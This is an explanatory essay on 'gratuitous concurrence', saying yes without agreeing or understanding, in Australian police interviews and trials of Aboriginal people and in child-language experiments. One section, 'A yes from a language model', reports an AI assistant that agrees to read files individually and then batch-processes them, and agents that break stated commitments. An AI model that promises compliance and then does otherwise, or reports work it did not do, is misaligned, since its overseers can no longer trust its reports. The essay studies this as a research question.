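# Gratuitous concurrence in legal and clinical interviews and what it teaches about agreement by AI models

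## What is gratuitous concurrence?

Gratuitous concurrence is answering yes to a question regardless of whether one agrees with it or has understood it. Linguists have studied it mainly in Australia, in police officers' and lawyers' questioning of Aboriginal people. The term dates back at least to Liberman's *Ambiguity and gratuitous concurrence in inter-cultural communication* (1980), and written observations of the behaviour date back to the mid-nineteenth century.

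Suppose a police officer asks a young man, "You were at the shop on Friday night, weren't you?" and he says yes. Ten minutes later the officer asks, "So you were at home all Friday night?" and he says yes again. Both answers cannot be true, so the officer may decide that he is lying or has changed his story. But his answers may have had nothing to do with where he was. He may have lost track of the question, or thought that yes was the polite thing to say to a police officer.

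The linguist Diana Eades (2016), in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use*, defines gratuitous concurrence as "the act of saying yes to a question" whether or not the speaker agrees with the proposition in it "or even understands it". Such an answer can still be true, and the young man may really have been at the shop. His yes is gratuitous because he would have said it either way, so the officer has learned almost nothing from it.

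A made-up example shows how much less the officer learns from a yes when the man tends to agree regardless of the truth. Suppose the officer thinks it equally likely that the man was or wasn't at the shop. If the man says yes 95 times in 100 when the suggestion is true and 10 times in 100 when it is false, his yes should raise the officer's estimate from 50% to about 90%. If he says yes 90 times in 100 even when the suggestion is false, his yes should raise the estimate only to about 51%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two rates, and gratuitous concurrence pushes that ratio towards one.

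Eades, Fraser and Heydon's *Forensic Linguistics in Australia* describes a widespread legal assumption that "yes", in reply to a question seeking confirmation, always signals agreement because the word means the same thing in every setting. But one judge in Western Australia refused to treat a suspect's "yes" to "do you understand?" as a sign that he had understood.

### Four uses of yes

People use the word for several purposes, and a questioner can easily mistake one for another.

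A yes may show only that someone is listening. Wikipedia's *Backchannel (linguistics)* includes the 1970 passage in which the linguist Victor Yngve coined the term "back channel" for the brief signals, such as "uh-huh", that a listener sends without trying to take over. Someone who murmurs "yes, yes" on the phone while a friend complains is doing this. California Courts' *Tools for Dealing with Cross-Cultural Communication Issues* advises judges that "Yes" or "OK" may mean only that the person has heard.

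A yes may also show deference. Eades described this use in a 1992 handbook for lawyers, in a passage reproduced in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commission Submission on Common Difficulties Facing Aboriginal Witnesses* (2012). She wrote that the speaker often hopes to seem "obliging, and socially amenable", and so to get on well with the questioner. This yes is about their relationship and has little to do with the content of the question.

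Police officers and lawyers usually want an assertion, in which the speaker puts something forward as true. A bare yes is the normal form here too. Enfield et al. (2018) compared replies to yes/no questions in fourteen languages and found that speakers of every language could answer with a short word or gesture (yes, mm, a nod) or by repeating some or all of the question. In general, speakers strongly preferred the short form. A witness who is carefully confirming a fact and a witness who is being polite will therefore tend to give the same short reply, and in both cases the questioner has supplied all the content.

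Even a sincere answer can be misunderstood. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission, speakers of some varieties of Aboriginal English answer a negative question such as "Didn't you see him?" the opposite way from speakers of standard English. Japanese speakers likewise say yes to confirm the negative wording. A lawyer who gets this wrong has misunderstood a sincere answer, which is a different mistake from accepting a gratuitous one. A yes to an either/or question may not answer it at all. The judge in one South Australian trial complained that counsel kept asking questions like "Did you go out or did you stay at home?" and getting yes for an answer, but he did not blame the witnesses.

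Lastly, a yes can commit the speaker to do something. Someone who says yes to "Will you come to court on Tuesday?" has promised to come. Some languages distinguish this kind of yes from one that affirms a statement. Brazilian Portuguese speakers typically answer an order or a proposal with *tá*, and use *é* for affirmation in general. English speakers use yes or OK for both. A questioner can check an assertion immediately against whatever evidence exists, but has to wait to see whether the speaker keeps a commitment.

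A single yes can be several of these at once, or the speaker can mean one and the listener hear another. Suppose a magistrate asks, "Do you understand that you have to be in the house by nine every night?" and the defendant says yes. The magistrate may hear an assertion that the defendant understands the condition and a commitment to be home by nine. The defendant may have meant only that he was paying attention to an important person. In most gratuitous concurrence, the speaker says yes to show that they are listening or being deferential, and the questioner records it as an assertion or a commitment.

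### Acquiescence bias, suggestibility and lying

Psychologists and survey researchers use a related concept, acquiescence bias, which is a tendency to agree with statements or answer yes whatever their content. It is a pattern across a set of answers, which a researcher can detect by including pairs of questions worded in opposite directions and counting how often people say yes to both. The officer in the invented case happened to ask one such pair, which is far too few to characterise anyone. The young man might judge every item in a questionnaire on its content at home and still say yes to everything in a police station. The term gratuitous concurrence refers to how he answers that officer on that occasion.

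Suggestibility is a readiness to accept information contained in a question as true. It differs from gratuitous concurrence in what the person believes afterwards. Suppose a friend asks the young man the next day what he did on Friday. If the officer's question persuaded him that he was at the shop, he will tell the friend so, but if he was only going along with the officer, he will say that he stayed at home. Legal writing often blurs this distinction. Eades herself says that gratuitous concurrence makes many Aboriginal people "suggestible" in interviews, by which she seems to mean that their answers follow the question, whatever they privately think. Elsewhere, Eades and colleagues give the suggestibility of children and gratuitous concurrence as separate reasons why repeating a question is a poor test of truthfulness.

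Gratuitous concurrence is different from lying. A liar says something he believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. A person who did not understand the question has no belief about it to misreport, and a person who says yes out of courtesy may not realize that anyone will treat it as testimony. The case is harder when a suspect understands the question, knows the answer is no, and says yes because he wants to go home. He can probably see that the officer will be misled. By this definition he is still not lying, because he is not trying to mislead the officer, but someone who counts any knowing falsehood as a lie would disagree. Either way, the record contains a false statement, and asking whether the suspect is honest will not help the officer much in discovering that it is false.

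### A way of handling questions

Most Indigenous people in Australia speak some form of Aboriginal English. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) traces it to forced contact between Indigenous people and English-speaking settlers, and describes a range of varieties. The "heavier" ones are close to Kriol, a creole of northern Australia, and speakers of standard English mostly cannot understand them. The "lighter" ones sound much like general Australian English, apart from features such as the double subject in "My niece, she did it." Outsiders often mistake the whole range for incorrect English.

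Lawyers are most likely to misunderstand speakers of the lighter varieties of Aboriginal English, because the familiar grammar hides the fact that people may be using the language differently. Eades's standard example is silence. In many Western societies, a pause of more than about a second in an interview suggests that the speaker has nothing to say or is making something up, but in much Aboriginal conversation silence is a useful part of the exchange. Speakers may also use "yes" differently in reply to direct questions, and this difference can persist in someone whose English looks entirely ordinary on a transcript.

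Eades attributes these habits to whom a person grew up talking to and whether they have spent long periods in places where people use English in the mainstream way. She argues against what she calls a "deficit view", in which courts treat Aboriginal ways of speaking as another symptom of social disadvantage. Drinking and violence, which come up constantly in sentencing, have no inherent connection with how someone answers a question. Aboriginal people also differ in how they answer questions. Eades (2015) stresses the diversity of Aboriginal cultures and ways of communicating before generalising, and the model jury directions she wrote with the judge Dean Mildren repeatedly use qualifiers such as "many", "often" and "may".

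The pattern also occurs among people who are not Aboriginal. The California advice on yes and nodding covers cross-cultural exchanges in general. In a University of New England profile, Eades describes a 2020 case in which an Australian High Court judge drew on her research in discussing a Vietnamese defendant, and she takes this as recognition that the problems she has studied affect other groups. Both are fairly weak evidence, since the California advice is guidance rather than research and the case concerned the general unfairness of cross-examining a man with evident linguistic disadvantages. Broader evidence comes from survey researchers and clinicians, who have studied related kinds of yes-saying in many populations, including people answering in their first language. The strong tendency Eades reports among Aboriginal speakers in interviews concerns how people handle a particular kind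 of questioning, and it gives no reason to think that these speakers are less truthful or less able than anyone else.

### A yes from a language model

A similar-looking problem has appeared in AI. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each file individually, without scripts. The assistant replies, "Yes, I will read each file individually." It then summarises all fifty files in a single batched call.

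The assistant in the example is built on a language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of writing to produce text by predicting what should come next. A language model on its own can only write. It becomes an agent when it is connected to software tools that let it open files or run programs. The surrounding software automatically records each tool use in an action log, regardless of what the model writes. The auditor can therefore consult two accounts of the same job, the model's own and the log.

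Developers also train most assistants on human preferences. Usually, people compare alternative replies and pick the one they like better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more replies of that kind. Shin argues that this helps explain the auditor's trouble. If the people judging see only the text, they can reward a willing yes whether or not the assistant goes on to do the work it promised.

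Of the four uses, the assistant's yes has the form of a commitment. The yeses that cause the most trouble in police interviews are those that officers hear as assertions about what happened or about whether the suspect has understood. The two problems therefore differ slightly at first. They become more alike when an agent later reports that it has read every file, because that report is an assertion, and the auditor can check it against the log.

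How often a model fails to do what it agreed to do depends heavily on the task and the model. Shin's models, older ones such as GPT-4o, ignored the file instruction every time under default conditions. The three models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) broke their stated commitment in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. But they had expressed strong commitment in every run, so their agreement, though usually kept, was useless for telling good runs from bad ones. The police officer in the invented case had much the same problem.

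In both cases, someone who would like to hear yes asks a question, or gives an instruction, to which yes is the easiest reply. They then rely on that yes without checking it, although the officer could have asked the young man to describe his Friday and the auditor could have opened the log. The comparison is between these questioning situations, not between Aboriginal witnesses, or any other people, and machines. The young man remembers his Friday night, has reasons for wanting to get along with a policeman, and may go to prison because of one word. A language model's yes can be unreliable without any such memory, motive or risk. Saying that a model "agrees" or "promises" describes the text it produces and leaves open what, if anything, lies behind it. No study seems to have examined the human and AI cases together, so the claim that a cause or remedy carries over from one to the other is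 an argument that needs separate evidence about people and about models.

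## What does it look like in police interviews and courts?

The oldest evidence of gratuitous concurrence consists of remarks made from the mid-nineteenth century onwards by people who dealt with Aboriginal witnesses. Eades and colleagues count anthropologists and judges among these observers. Mildren's *Redressing the Imbalance Against Aboriginals in the Criminal Justice System* (1997) cites a 1947 article by the anthropologist A. P. Elkin and the Anunga guidelines, which a Northern Territory judge issued for police interviews in 1976. The judge had observed that Aboriginal people tend to answer leading questions (questions that suggest their own answers) in the way they think the questioner wants. The nineteenth-century observers had no recordings, so nobody can check whether a witness who seemed too agreeable had misheard the question, was frightened, or simply agreed. Later observers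 had probably heard of the earlier remarks, so theirs are weaker evidence than independent observations would be.

The sociologist Kenneth Liberman did fieldwork among Aboriginal people in Central Australia and followed recordings of their conversations, with each other and with white Australians, turn by turn. A fieldworker can see what led up to a yes and what the speaker did next, which a judge's passing remark leaves out. But many people in that region speak English as a second language or hardly at all, so Liberman's material is only indirect evidence about, say, a Brisbane teenager who has spoken English all his life.

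Eades began by studying people like that teenager. In her doctoral research, she found that many Aboriginal people whose first language is English use it in Aboriginal ways. According to the University of New England profile, a lawyer and a social worker then saw that this might matter in police interviews. She has written expert reports for more than thirty years. Her evidence combines fieldwork on how people talk to each other, close reading of court transcripts and police interviews, and expert testimony, which one side's lawyers requested in most of these cases.

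This evidence doesn't show how often a yes from an Aboriginal witness, or from anyone else, is gratuitous. Lawyers call in a linguist when they already suspect that something has gone wrong, so Eades's cases don't represent ordinary interviews. A proper count would need a sample of ordinary interviews and a separate way of knowing what each person believed when they said yes. Eades's phrase "strong Aboriginal tendency" sums up long experience and many other people's observations, and it can't be converted into a percentage.

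### Condren's confession

In the 1980s a Queensland court convicted Kelvin Condren, an Aboriginal man, of a murder to which he had apparently confessed. Police did not yet have to record interviews electronically, and officers sometimes invented admissions, a practice known as verballing. The evidence against Condren included a typed, supposedly verbatim interview transcript. Eades compared its wording with Condren's dialect of Aboriginal English and reported that he was highly unlikely to have used that language.

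That argument is about who composed the words, and it would hold even if the suspect never said yes in the transcript. *The case for Condren* (Eades, 1993) added the argument that the alleged confession depended on a misreading of how speakers of Aboriginal English handle questions and answers. An invented example shows how this might happen. An officer asks, "You were angry with him, weren't you?" The suspect says yes to be obliging, and the officer types, "I was angry with him," so someone reading the page would think the suspect had volunteered a motive.

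The two arguments are somewhat at odds. If the police made up an answer, there was no yes for them to misread. They could have misread some answers and invented others in the same document, but proving each fault takes different evidence. A journalist eventually proved that Condren had been in prison when the murder took place. The university's profile of Eades seems to describe the same case, without naming Condren, and gives the length of the wrongful imprisonment as seven years. The alibi shows that the confession was false, but without a recording nobody can find out which of the answers, if any, began as a polite yes.

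In 1987, Queensland's Court of Criminal Appeal kept Eades's report out of Condren's appeal. Mildren quotes Justice Ambrose, who thought that the speech habits of Aboriginal people in general were irrelevant because the jury had to consider the characteristics of one man. He had a point. A tendency in a group does not show what one member meant by one answer, and this problem comes up again in most of the later cases. But Eades had looked at how Condren himself spoke. Another of the court's reasons was much worse. According to Eades and colleagues, the judges explained language by biology and held, in effect, that Condren's mother was not dark-skinned enough.

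### David's yes in the Pinkenba case

In May 1994 six armed police officers took three Aboriginal boys, aged 12, 13 and 14, from a Brisbane mall, drove them 14 kilometres out of town and left them at night in an industrial wasteland in the suburb of Pinkenba. They did not charge the boys. Queensland's Criminal Justice Commission brought a case against the officers for unlawfully depriving the boys of their liberty, and in February 1995 a magistrate held a committal hearing, which decides whether a case goes to trial. The boys gave evidence for the prosecution. The defence argued that the boys had given up their liberty voluntarily, which made sense only if they had known they could refuse to get into the police cars.

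*Courtroom Talk and Neocolonial Control* (Gruber, 2009), a review of Eades's book of the same name, describes a defence barrister's cross-examination of the youngest boy, whom Eades calls David. The barrister asked whether David had been walking around the streets of Brisbane that night, and David quietly said "yeh". The barrister then asked about the early morning, and after a pause David said "yeh" again. But when the barrister asked, "Was that common for you to do that?", David said no.

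The barrister reminded David that cameras photograph people in the streets, and asked, "Was it common for you to walk around the streets?" David said nothing for 4.1 seconds. The barrister said, "It was, wasn't it?" and David was silent for another 3.3 seconds. The barrister shouted, "Wasn't it?" and David said yes. The barrister demanded to know why he had lied. David replied, "I didn't know what you meant," and the barrister insisted that he had known.

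Eades suggests that the final yes was gratuitous concurrence. The evidence for this is the context, not the word itself. David had already given the opposite answer, and the barrister then shouted and twice told him which answer he wanted. David was 12, and children of any background sometimes change a no to a yes when an adult keeps asking. He was also an Aboriginal boy facing a kind of questioning in which many Aboriginal people say yes regardless. Together, these facts make it quite likely that by that point he would have said yes whatever the truth was.

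But there are other explanations. Eades herself thinks David may not have understood what "common for you to do that" referred to, which may partly explain why his answer changed. Gruber's explanation is neater. The barrister had just mentioned the early morning, so "that" most naturally meant walking around in the early morning, and David may have said no because he did not usually do so. The second question left out the time. David may often have walked around the streets at other hours, in which case both answers were true and his yes was sincere. The barrister's own theory was that David lied until he remembered the cameras.

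Gruber's reading explains both answers without supposing that David gave in or lied. It explains the two silences and the shout less well, since a boy who found the second question easy might have answered it the first time. But many Aboriginal speakers leave a silence before they answer, so the delay may not mean that he found the question hard. David's remark that he had not known what the barrister meant fits both Eades's reading and Gruber's, but a frightened child who had lied might also have said it.

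No known test settles what David meant. An analyst can show that his yes is poor evidence, because he might well have said yes whether or not it was true. This is a weaker claim than saying his yes was false, but it is often all a court needs to decide how much to rely on an answer.

The magistrate found for the police. A year later, a judge reviewed the decision and agreed, saying that the boys had given their evidence "in unequivocal terms". Eades's analysis suggests that some of those terms came from the barristers. The boys testified that the police had "told" them to get into the car, and defence counsel changed this to "ask". They also changed "wandering around" to "prowling". Eades and colleagues describe a legal assumption that a witness's story is entirely the witness's own, but in cross-examination the questioner partly creates the story. The barristers had reason to know this,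 because Eades's 1992 handbook for lawyers was on their table.

After the case, the Criminal Justice Commission began a large research project on how Aboriginal people fare as witnesses. The project led to changes in Queensland's Evidence Act in 2003. Eades doubts that these changes are fundamental enough, because courts still make the same assumptions about what questions and answers show.

### Saying yes to a police caution

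A police caution tells a suspect that he need not answer questions and that a court may hear anything he says. Officers usually ask whether he understands, but Mildren thinks a yes answer is worthless in most cases.

A more specific question can mislead them too. Suppose an officer asks, "Do you have to answer my questions?" and the suspect says yes. He seems to have missed the point of the caution. Mildren suggests that he may be using "have to" to mean "want to", or saying yes out of politeness. He may even understand the question and answer it accurately, because his relatives have told him that he must talk. They may fear that they will suffer customary retaliation unless the police deal with him.

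In R v Aubrey (1995), the Queensland Court of Appeal considered the case of a 16-year-old from Cherbourg, the state's largest Aboriginal community, who had punched a man outside a hotel. The man died, and a court convicted the boy of manslaughter. The evidence included a confession in his answers to police. They had interviewed him without a lawyer, although a police directive required one for "persons under disability". The directive put many, but not all, Aboriginal people in that category.

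The majority dismissed his appeal. Justice Davies found that the boy had no difficulty with English, relying on transcripts and on the trial judge's observation that he had given "some quite long descriptive answers". Fitzgerald, the court's president, dissented and would have excluded the admissions. He referred to cultural problems with the reliability of confessions that Aboriginal people make to "white persons in positions of authority". He also rejected the trial judge's view that the rules were meant for "tribal people withdrawn from the European way of living". He did not mention gratuitous concurrence by name, so the case is only an indirect ruling on it.

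Davies's evidence deserves some weight. A suspect who describes a fight at length supplies the content himself, and a listener can judge his account. But telling a story fluently does not show that he understood a caution. In the District Court of Queensland's *R v Casey* (2014), the suspect told her story fluently but misunderstood the caution in the same interview. A constable in the small town of Normanton cautioned Elizabeth Casey, a 47-year-old Aboriginal woman whom the police suspected of wounding her partner, and asked whether she understood. She said yes. When he asked what the caution meant to her, she said, "I gotta make a statement."

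Judge Bradley watched the recording. The officers, neither of whom had heard of gratuitous concurrence, had looked down at their forms while they read the caution aloud. The constable had read quickly, and Casey had looked blank. When they moved on to the night of the wounding, she became animated and told the story readily. The judge thought that when she answered yes to the caution, her agreement appeared to be gratuitous, and excluded the interview, although there was no reason to think Casey's admissions were unreliable. The police had failed to notify a legal aid organisation or arrange a support person, and with that help she would probably not have made the admissions.

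The strongest judicial statement on the subject came in Western Australia v Gibson, also in 2014. Gene Gibson came from Kiwirrkurra, a remote desert community, and spoke three Aboriginal languages but only some English. In August 2012 detectives questioned him about the death of Josh Warneke, a young man killed in Broome two years earlier. They had decided to treat him as a witness, according to the Corruption and Crime Commission's report on its inquiry into the investigation, *Report on Operation Aviemore* (2015). The press article *Indigenous Australian Gene Gibson was lost in translation* (2018) recounts Justice Hall's finding that the police interviewed him for about nine hours in English, without an interpreter, a lawyer or a proper warning that he was a suspect. At first Gibson said he had driven past a body. Later he said he had hit Warneke with a car, which the autopsy ruled out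 as the cause of death, then that he had used a rock, and then a pole.

Hall did not take Gibson's yes to "do you understand?" at face value. Eades and colleagues report that he questioned the "assumption that the answers given always reflect an understanding of the questions asked". He had help from four linguists, whose evidence the University of New England's *Linguistic challenges to/in/for police interviews with partial speakers of English* discusses. They drew attention to the "interview friend", who is supposed to support the suspect but whom the police also expected to help explain his rights. Hall found that while the police were telling Gibson about his rights in English, an older male relative to whom he owed respect was pressing him, in his first language, to do the opposite.

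Hall ruled the interviews inadmissible, and prosecutors dropped the murder charge. Gibson was instead sentenced to seven and a half years for manslaughter, but an appeal court quashed that conviction in April 2017. Eades (2018) argues in *Communicating the Right to Silence to Aboriginal Suspects* that the ruling matters for any suspect whose English is too limited to understand the right to silence and how to use it. This seems right, partly because little of the case depends on a specifically Aboriginal way of saying yes. Gibson's English was very poor, a relative was putting pressure on him, and SBS's *WA court open to manslaughter acquittal for cognitively impaired man* reported that he also had a cognitive impairment. Any one of these could have led him to say yes without understanding, and Hall did not need to decide which one had.

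In a more recent case, *R v Ngakyunkwokka* (2021), Justice Henry of the Supreme Court of Queensland excluded a police interview with Kyle Ngakyunkwokka, an 18-year-old from the remote community of Aurukun whose first language was Wik. He excluded it because the police had not notified a legal aid organisation or had a support person present during questioning, as Queensland law required. The ruling can look like one about gratuitous concurrence, but that was not the basis for excluding the interview.

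The yeses also mattered at an earlier step, when the police had to decide whether to notify anyone. They did not need to if they reasonably suspected that the young man was at no disadvantage compared with Australians generally. The detective said that he had satisfied himself of this during the interview, and Henry got the impression that he had given weight to the many short answers. When the detective asked what the caution meant, the young man said that his words would be recorded, "and can be charged". Henry called this answer nonsensical because the young man was already in custody on a murder charge. The detective gave the correct explanation, and the young man went back to saying "yeah". Henry pointed out that such answers would show understanding only if one assumed that the suspect was not disadvantaged, which was what the detective had to find out.

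Henry also gave little weight to a better answer from an earlier interview. In 2018 the young man had explained a caution by saying, "I don't have to answer any questions," but the officer had just used some of the same words. Linguists call taking up a questioner's words "scaffolding". Because of it, an officer can learn almost as little from a whole sentence as from a yes.

It was also unclear why a defendant charged with murder had asked to see detectives. Henry inferred that the defendant thought he had to complete an interview after his arrest, since he had been too tired to finish one the day before. If so, he was sincere when he agreed that he wanted to be interviewed, but mistaken about his position. His account of the stabbing, however, matched the CCTV footage, and Henry thought it seemed reliable. A month later, a jury convicted the defendant of murder without hearing the interview,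 and his appeals failed.

A judge can doubt every "yes" a suspect gave to questions about their rights and still believe the confession that follows. In Casey and Ngakyunkwokka, the police obtained the admissions unfairly, and the judges did not have to find that anyone had agreed to something false.

### Whether to stop leading questions

In court, leading questions are the cross-examiner's main tool. A barrister puts the opposing version of events to a witness ("You hit Fred first, didn't you?") and sees whether the witness holds firm. Mildren quotes Justice Barry's explanation in Mooney v James (1949) of why courts allow such questions. Courts assume that a witness who favours one side, and knows that the other side is questioning him, will be on his guard against suggestion. Barry said that a judge who is satisfied that this assumption does not hold for a particular witness may forbid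 leading questions, because the answers would be worthless.

Mildren applied this to Aboriginal witnesses, proposing that a barrister should need the judge's permission to ask leading questions when a witness is "plainly Aboriginal by culture". The barrister could instead ask, "Who hit Fred with that nulla nulla the first time?" (a nulla nulla is a club). If the witness answers Matthew, the barrister can say he is thinking maybe it wasn't Matthew, and ask again who it was. Mildren conceded that after several such attempts, fairness would require the judge to let the barrister put the accusation directly, even though that is a leading question.

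His other measure was a direction to the jury before the prosecutor's opening. It warns that many Aboriginal people will say yes regardless to a question like "You saw the red car hit the blue car, didn't you?" It adds that they will often say no to "You didn't see the red car hit the blue car, did you?" for the same reason. A gratuitous answer can therefore be a no, if the question invites one. The direction also tells jurors that they alone decide which evidence to accept.

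Such a direction gets round the ruling in Condren that general evidence about Aboriginal speech is inadmissible. Mildren argued that it is like the warnings judges already give juries about other kinds of evidence that the courts have learned to treat with care. He gave the direction in Northern Territory trials for many years, and some judges in Western Australia adopted it.

The Western Australian case of Stack (2004) tested both measures. The accused, an Aboriginal man, was tried for manslaughter and unlawful wounding. One prosecution witness was an 18-year-old Aboriginal man from Perth. The trial judge gave the jury a Mildren-style direction at the beginning and end of the trial, and stopped defence counsel from asking this witness leading questions. The jury convicted, but two of the three appeal judges overturned the conviction. They held that the trial judge should not have stopped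 the leading questions, and they could not be satisfied that the ruling had caused no substantial miscarriage of justice.

The appeal judges accepted that gratuitous concurrence exists but asked whether this witness showed any sign of it. Justice Steytler noted that the witness lived with his father in a Perth suburb, had done well at high school until halfway through Year 10, was studying art and photography at a technical college, and spoke no Aboriginal languages. Steytler saw nothing in this to suggest that "any generalised phenomenon, such as that of gratuitous concurrence" applied to him. Two of the judges also cited passages in which the witness had disagreed with counsel's suggestions, sometimes "vigorously".

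Justice Murray, who dissented, took a similar view of the witness's background and thought from the transcript that the young man spoke ordinary English. But Murray noted that the trial judge, unlike the appeal judges, had seen and heard him answer questions, and was prepared to accept the trial judge's assessment.

Eades objects that the judges looked at the wrong facts. Schooling, a suburban address and the lack of an Aboriginal language often go with an ability to use English in the mainstream way, but they do not guarantee it. She thinks how a person uses yes and silence depends on the people they have spent time with, so she would have wanted to know whether the witness had grown up mostly among Aboriginal people. She also thinks looking for signs of difficulty is a mistake, because fluent speakers can have the same habits with yes and silence.

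Her objection is strong against relying on the suburb and the schooling, but weaker against relying on the witness's disagreements, which are direct evidence of how he responded to this barrister's leading questions. Someone who rejects several suggestions is not agreeing to everything, so his yes is better evidence than a yes from someone who has never said no. But David also said no shortly before he said yes. Disagreement early in a cross-examination does not show that a witness will still disagree after the fourth repetition, or that he understood the questions he said yes to. A judge would have to check when in the questioning the witness said no, and whether he stopped doing so.

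Even so, there is a good case for the majority's decision. The accused wanted to ask the leading questions, and he was facing prison. The witness might have been mistaken or lying, and the defence was entitled to find out. Mildren himself cites a High Court decision that judges should leave cross-examination to counsel as far as possible. If a judge wrongly permits leading questions, the prosecutor can ask the witness to clarify any gratuitous yeses, and the judge can warn the jury about them. But wrongly forbidding the questions takes away part of the accused's defence, and nobody can know what they would have brought out. Because there was real doubt about whether the witness needed protection, this risk was a reason to let counsel proceed.

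The same reasoning is harder to accept in Pinkenba, where the accused were police officers and the witnesses were children. The evidence that David needed protection was also much stronger there, because he was 12 and a barrister was shouting at him. Barry's test depends on the state of the particular witness, so it could have justified an intervention in Pinkenba without requiring one in Stack. But the judge has to assess that state during the cross-examination, often from the same short answers that are in doubt.

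### Whether to warn the jury

A warning interferes with the defence much less than a ban on leading questions, but judges and lawyers have resisted it too. R v Hart (2006) was the New South Wales trial of a non-Aboriginal man for the murder of one of three Aboriginal children from the small town of Bowraville. The prosecution planned to call 50 Aboriginal witnesses with links to the town. The investigating police officer had commissioned a report from Eades, so her account of the hearing is a participant's. She recommended a direction similar to Mildren's.

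Defence counsel said he did not dispute the general thrust of her report, then referred to the witnesses' "communication eccentricities". He argued that a jury direction would introduce "a whole range of assumptions which may or may not be appropriate". The prosecutor did not argue with him, and the lawyers and the judge agreed to tell the jury nothing specific about Aboriginal English.

Justice Hulme then told the jurors, in a general comment of his own, that some people have trouble understanding or expressing themselves, particularly those whose first language is not English. He said he had not "the foggiest idea" whether this would happen in the trial, and asked them to bear in mind each witness's apparent level of education. Eades points out that Aboriginal people in Bowraville are not second-language speakers of English. Hulme also attributed the whole difficulty to the witnesses, when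 the more likely problem was that jurors would misunderstand people who were expressing themselves perfectly well.

Defence counsel's worry was reasonable. A juror who hears that many Aboriginal people say yes regardless might discount a sincere and important yes, or decide that Aboriginal witnesses are unreliable in general. The qualifiers in the direction reduce this risk, though it is hard to tell by how much without testing it on jurors. But jurors who are given no direction still have assumptions of their own. In Bowles v Western Australia (2011), Justice Hall, who later decided Gibson, supported a trial judge's use of a Mildren direction for this reason. He saw a danger that jurors from the dominant culture would "unthinkingly assess a witness based upon their own unconscious assumptions", and one such assumption is that a person who says yes agrees.

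## Why do people say yes when they do not agree or understand?

Court cases are poor evidence about why people say yes, because several possible causes are usually present together. When Elizabeth Casey said she understood the caution, she was answering a police officer, the words were difficult, he had read them quickly, and the question needed only a one-word reply. Any of these might have led her to say yes. Experimenters can change one condition and keep the rest the same. Some of their most useful experiments ask young children questions that have no right answer.

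### Nonsense questions

In 1980 the psychologists Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions such as "Is milk bigger than water?" According to *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001), their results suggested that children do not ask for clarification or show uncertainty. The children tried to answer, which made it seem that a young child would answer any question from an adult.

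The form of a question strongly affected whether children tried to answer it. In *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000) asked 5- to 8-year-olds sensible and nonsensical questions. Half of each kind needed only a yes or no, and half were open questions, which leave the content to the person answering. Waterman (2024), in *From the archive*, gives the open example "What do feet have for breakfast?" The children tried to answer three-quarters of the nonsensical yes/no questions but only a small proportion of the nonsensical open ones.

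Three weeks later the researchers asked the same children which questions had been silly, and the children were nearly always right. This doesn't prove that they had noticed the nonsense the first time, because it is easier to spot when you've been told to look for it. But they had declined to answer most of the silly open questions, so they could notice nonsense during an interview. The nonsensical yes/no questions had all asked for a comparison between two things, but a second experiment ruled this out as the reason children answered them.

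A child can give a plausible answer to a yes/no question without understanding it, because the question supplies all the content. To answer the open question about what feet have for breakfast, the child would have to make up a meal. If the form of the question is the cause, the same person should give far fewer empty answers to open questions, even with the same questioner and topic, and these children did.

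The form of a yes/no question helps to explain why people answer when they could say that they don't understand, but something else must lead them to say yes. Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013), in *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, point out that the children in Waterman's research said no to nonsensical yes/no questions more often than they said yes.

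### Not understanding the words

Confusion seems to make very young children say yes. Fritzley (2000), in *Do Young Children Always Say Yes to Yes-No Questions?*, showed eight objects, some familiar and some not, to twenty children at each age from two to five. Some of her questions contained an invented word, as in "Is this for making socokie?" Two-year-olds said yes to 72% of these questions when the object was familiar and 87% when it was unfamiliar. Five-year-olds said yes to 14% and 9%. The two-year-olds also said yes to 71% of the intelligible questions about unfamiliar objects when the right answer was no. The published version, which has the same title (Fritzley and Lee, 2003), reports a consistent pattern across four experiments, with three-year-olds in between.

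Fritzley and colleagues later did the same with actions. An experimenter rolled a ball in front of the child and asked, "Did I roll the ball?", "Did I bounce the ball?" and "Did I twireno the ball?" Two-year-olds tended to say yes to every kind of question, even though nearly all the children could copy the actions afterwards and so had not forgotten them. In the first experiment, children aged three and over and a comparison group of thirty adults tended to say no to the nonsense questions. The experimenter told everyone three times that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer. Adults gave that answer to 43% of the nonsense questions, while children gave it to 1.6% of all the questions they were asked.

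Answering no is sensible here, because someone who has never heard of twirenoing can reasonably conclude that nobody has just done it to a ball. Fritzley and colleagues suggest that answering no may therefore not be a bias in the true sense. For these adults and for most children over three, not understanding a question does not explain saying yes.

It may still hold in a police station. "Twireno" is obviously strange, and the children were in their own day care, talking to a friendly adult about something they had just seen. A police caution consists mostly of ordinary words, so a suspect can misunderstand it without noticing. Answering no to "Do you understand?" also means admitting confusion, which is harder than denying that someone twirenoed a ball. *Children's requests for clarification in investigative interviews about suspected sexual abuse* (2016), which draws on 91 transcripts of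 real interviews, found that children rarely asked for clarification, which would have required the same admission.

Three-year-olds said yes more often in an older experiment. Fritzley describes how Fay (1975) said things like "El camino real?" to them with a rising intonation, and 62% said yes. Fritzley's own questions, which contained invented words, got yes rates of 32% to 46% from three-year-olds. The difference may be that her questions were otherwise in plain English, which gave the children something to reject, whereas Fay's gave them only the intonation of a question. If so, people may be more likely to say yes when they understand nothing than when they understand everything except one word.

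It is unclear why toddlers favour yes. *Interviewing preschoolers* (Mehrani and Peterson, 2017) describes a study that followed two children as they learned to answer questions. One had a strong bias towards yes, but yes was also much more likely to be the answer adults expected. A toddler who says yes to everything may therefore be right most of the time. Fritzley and colleagues also mention a social explanation, that small children say yes to please adults because it sounds more agreeable.

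These explanations predict different answers to negative questions. A child with a habit of saying yes should say yes to "You didn't colour the tree, did you?", while a child who is going along with the adult should say no. In *Young children's activity involvement and responses to yes/no questions*, Behzadnia and Mehrani Rad asked 107 Persian preschoolers positive and negative questions about a colouring activity and found a "compliance tendency", in which the children's answers followed the wording of the question. Most experiments with children can't distinguish habit from compliance because they use only positive questions.

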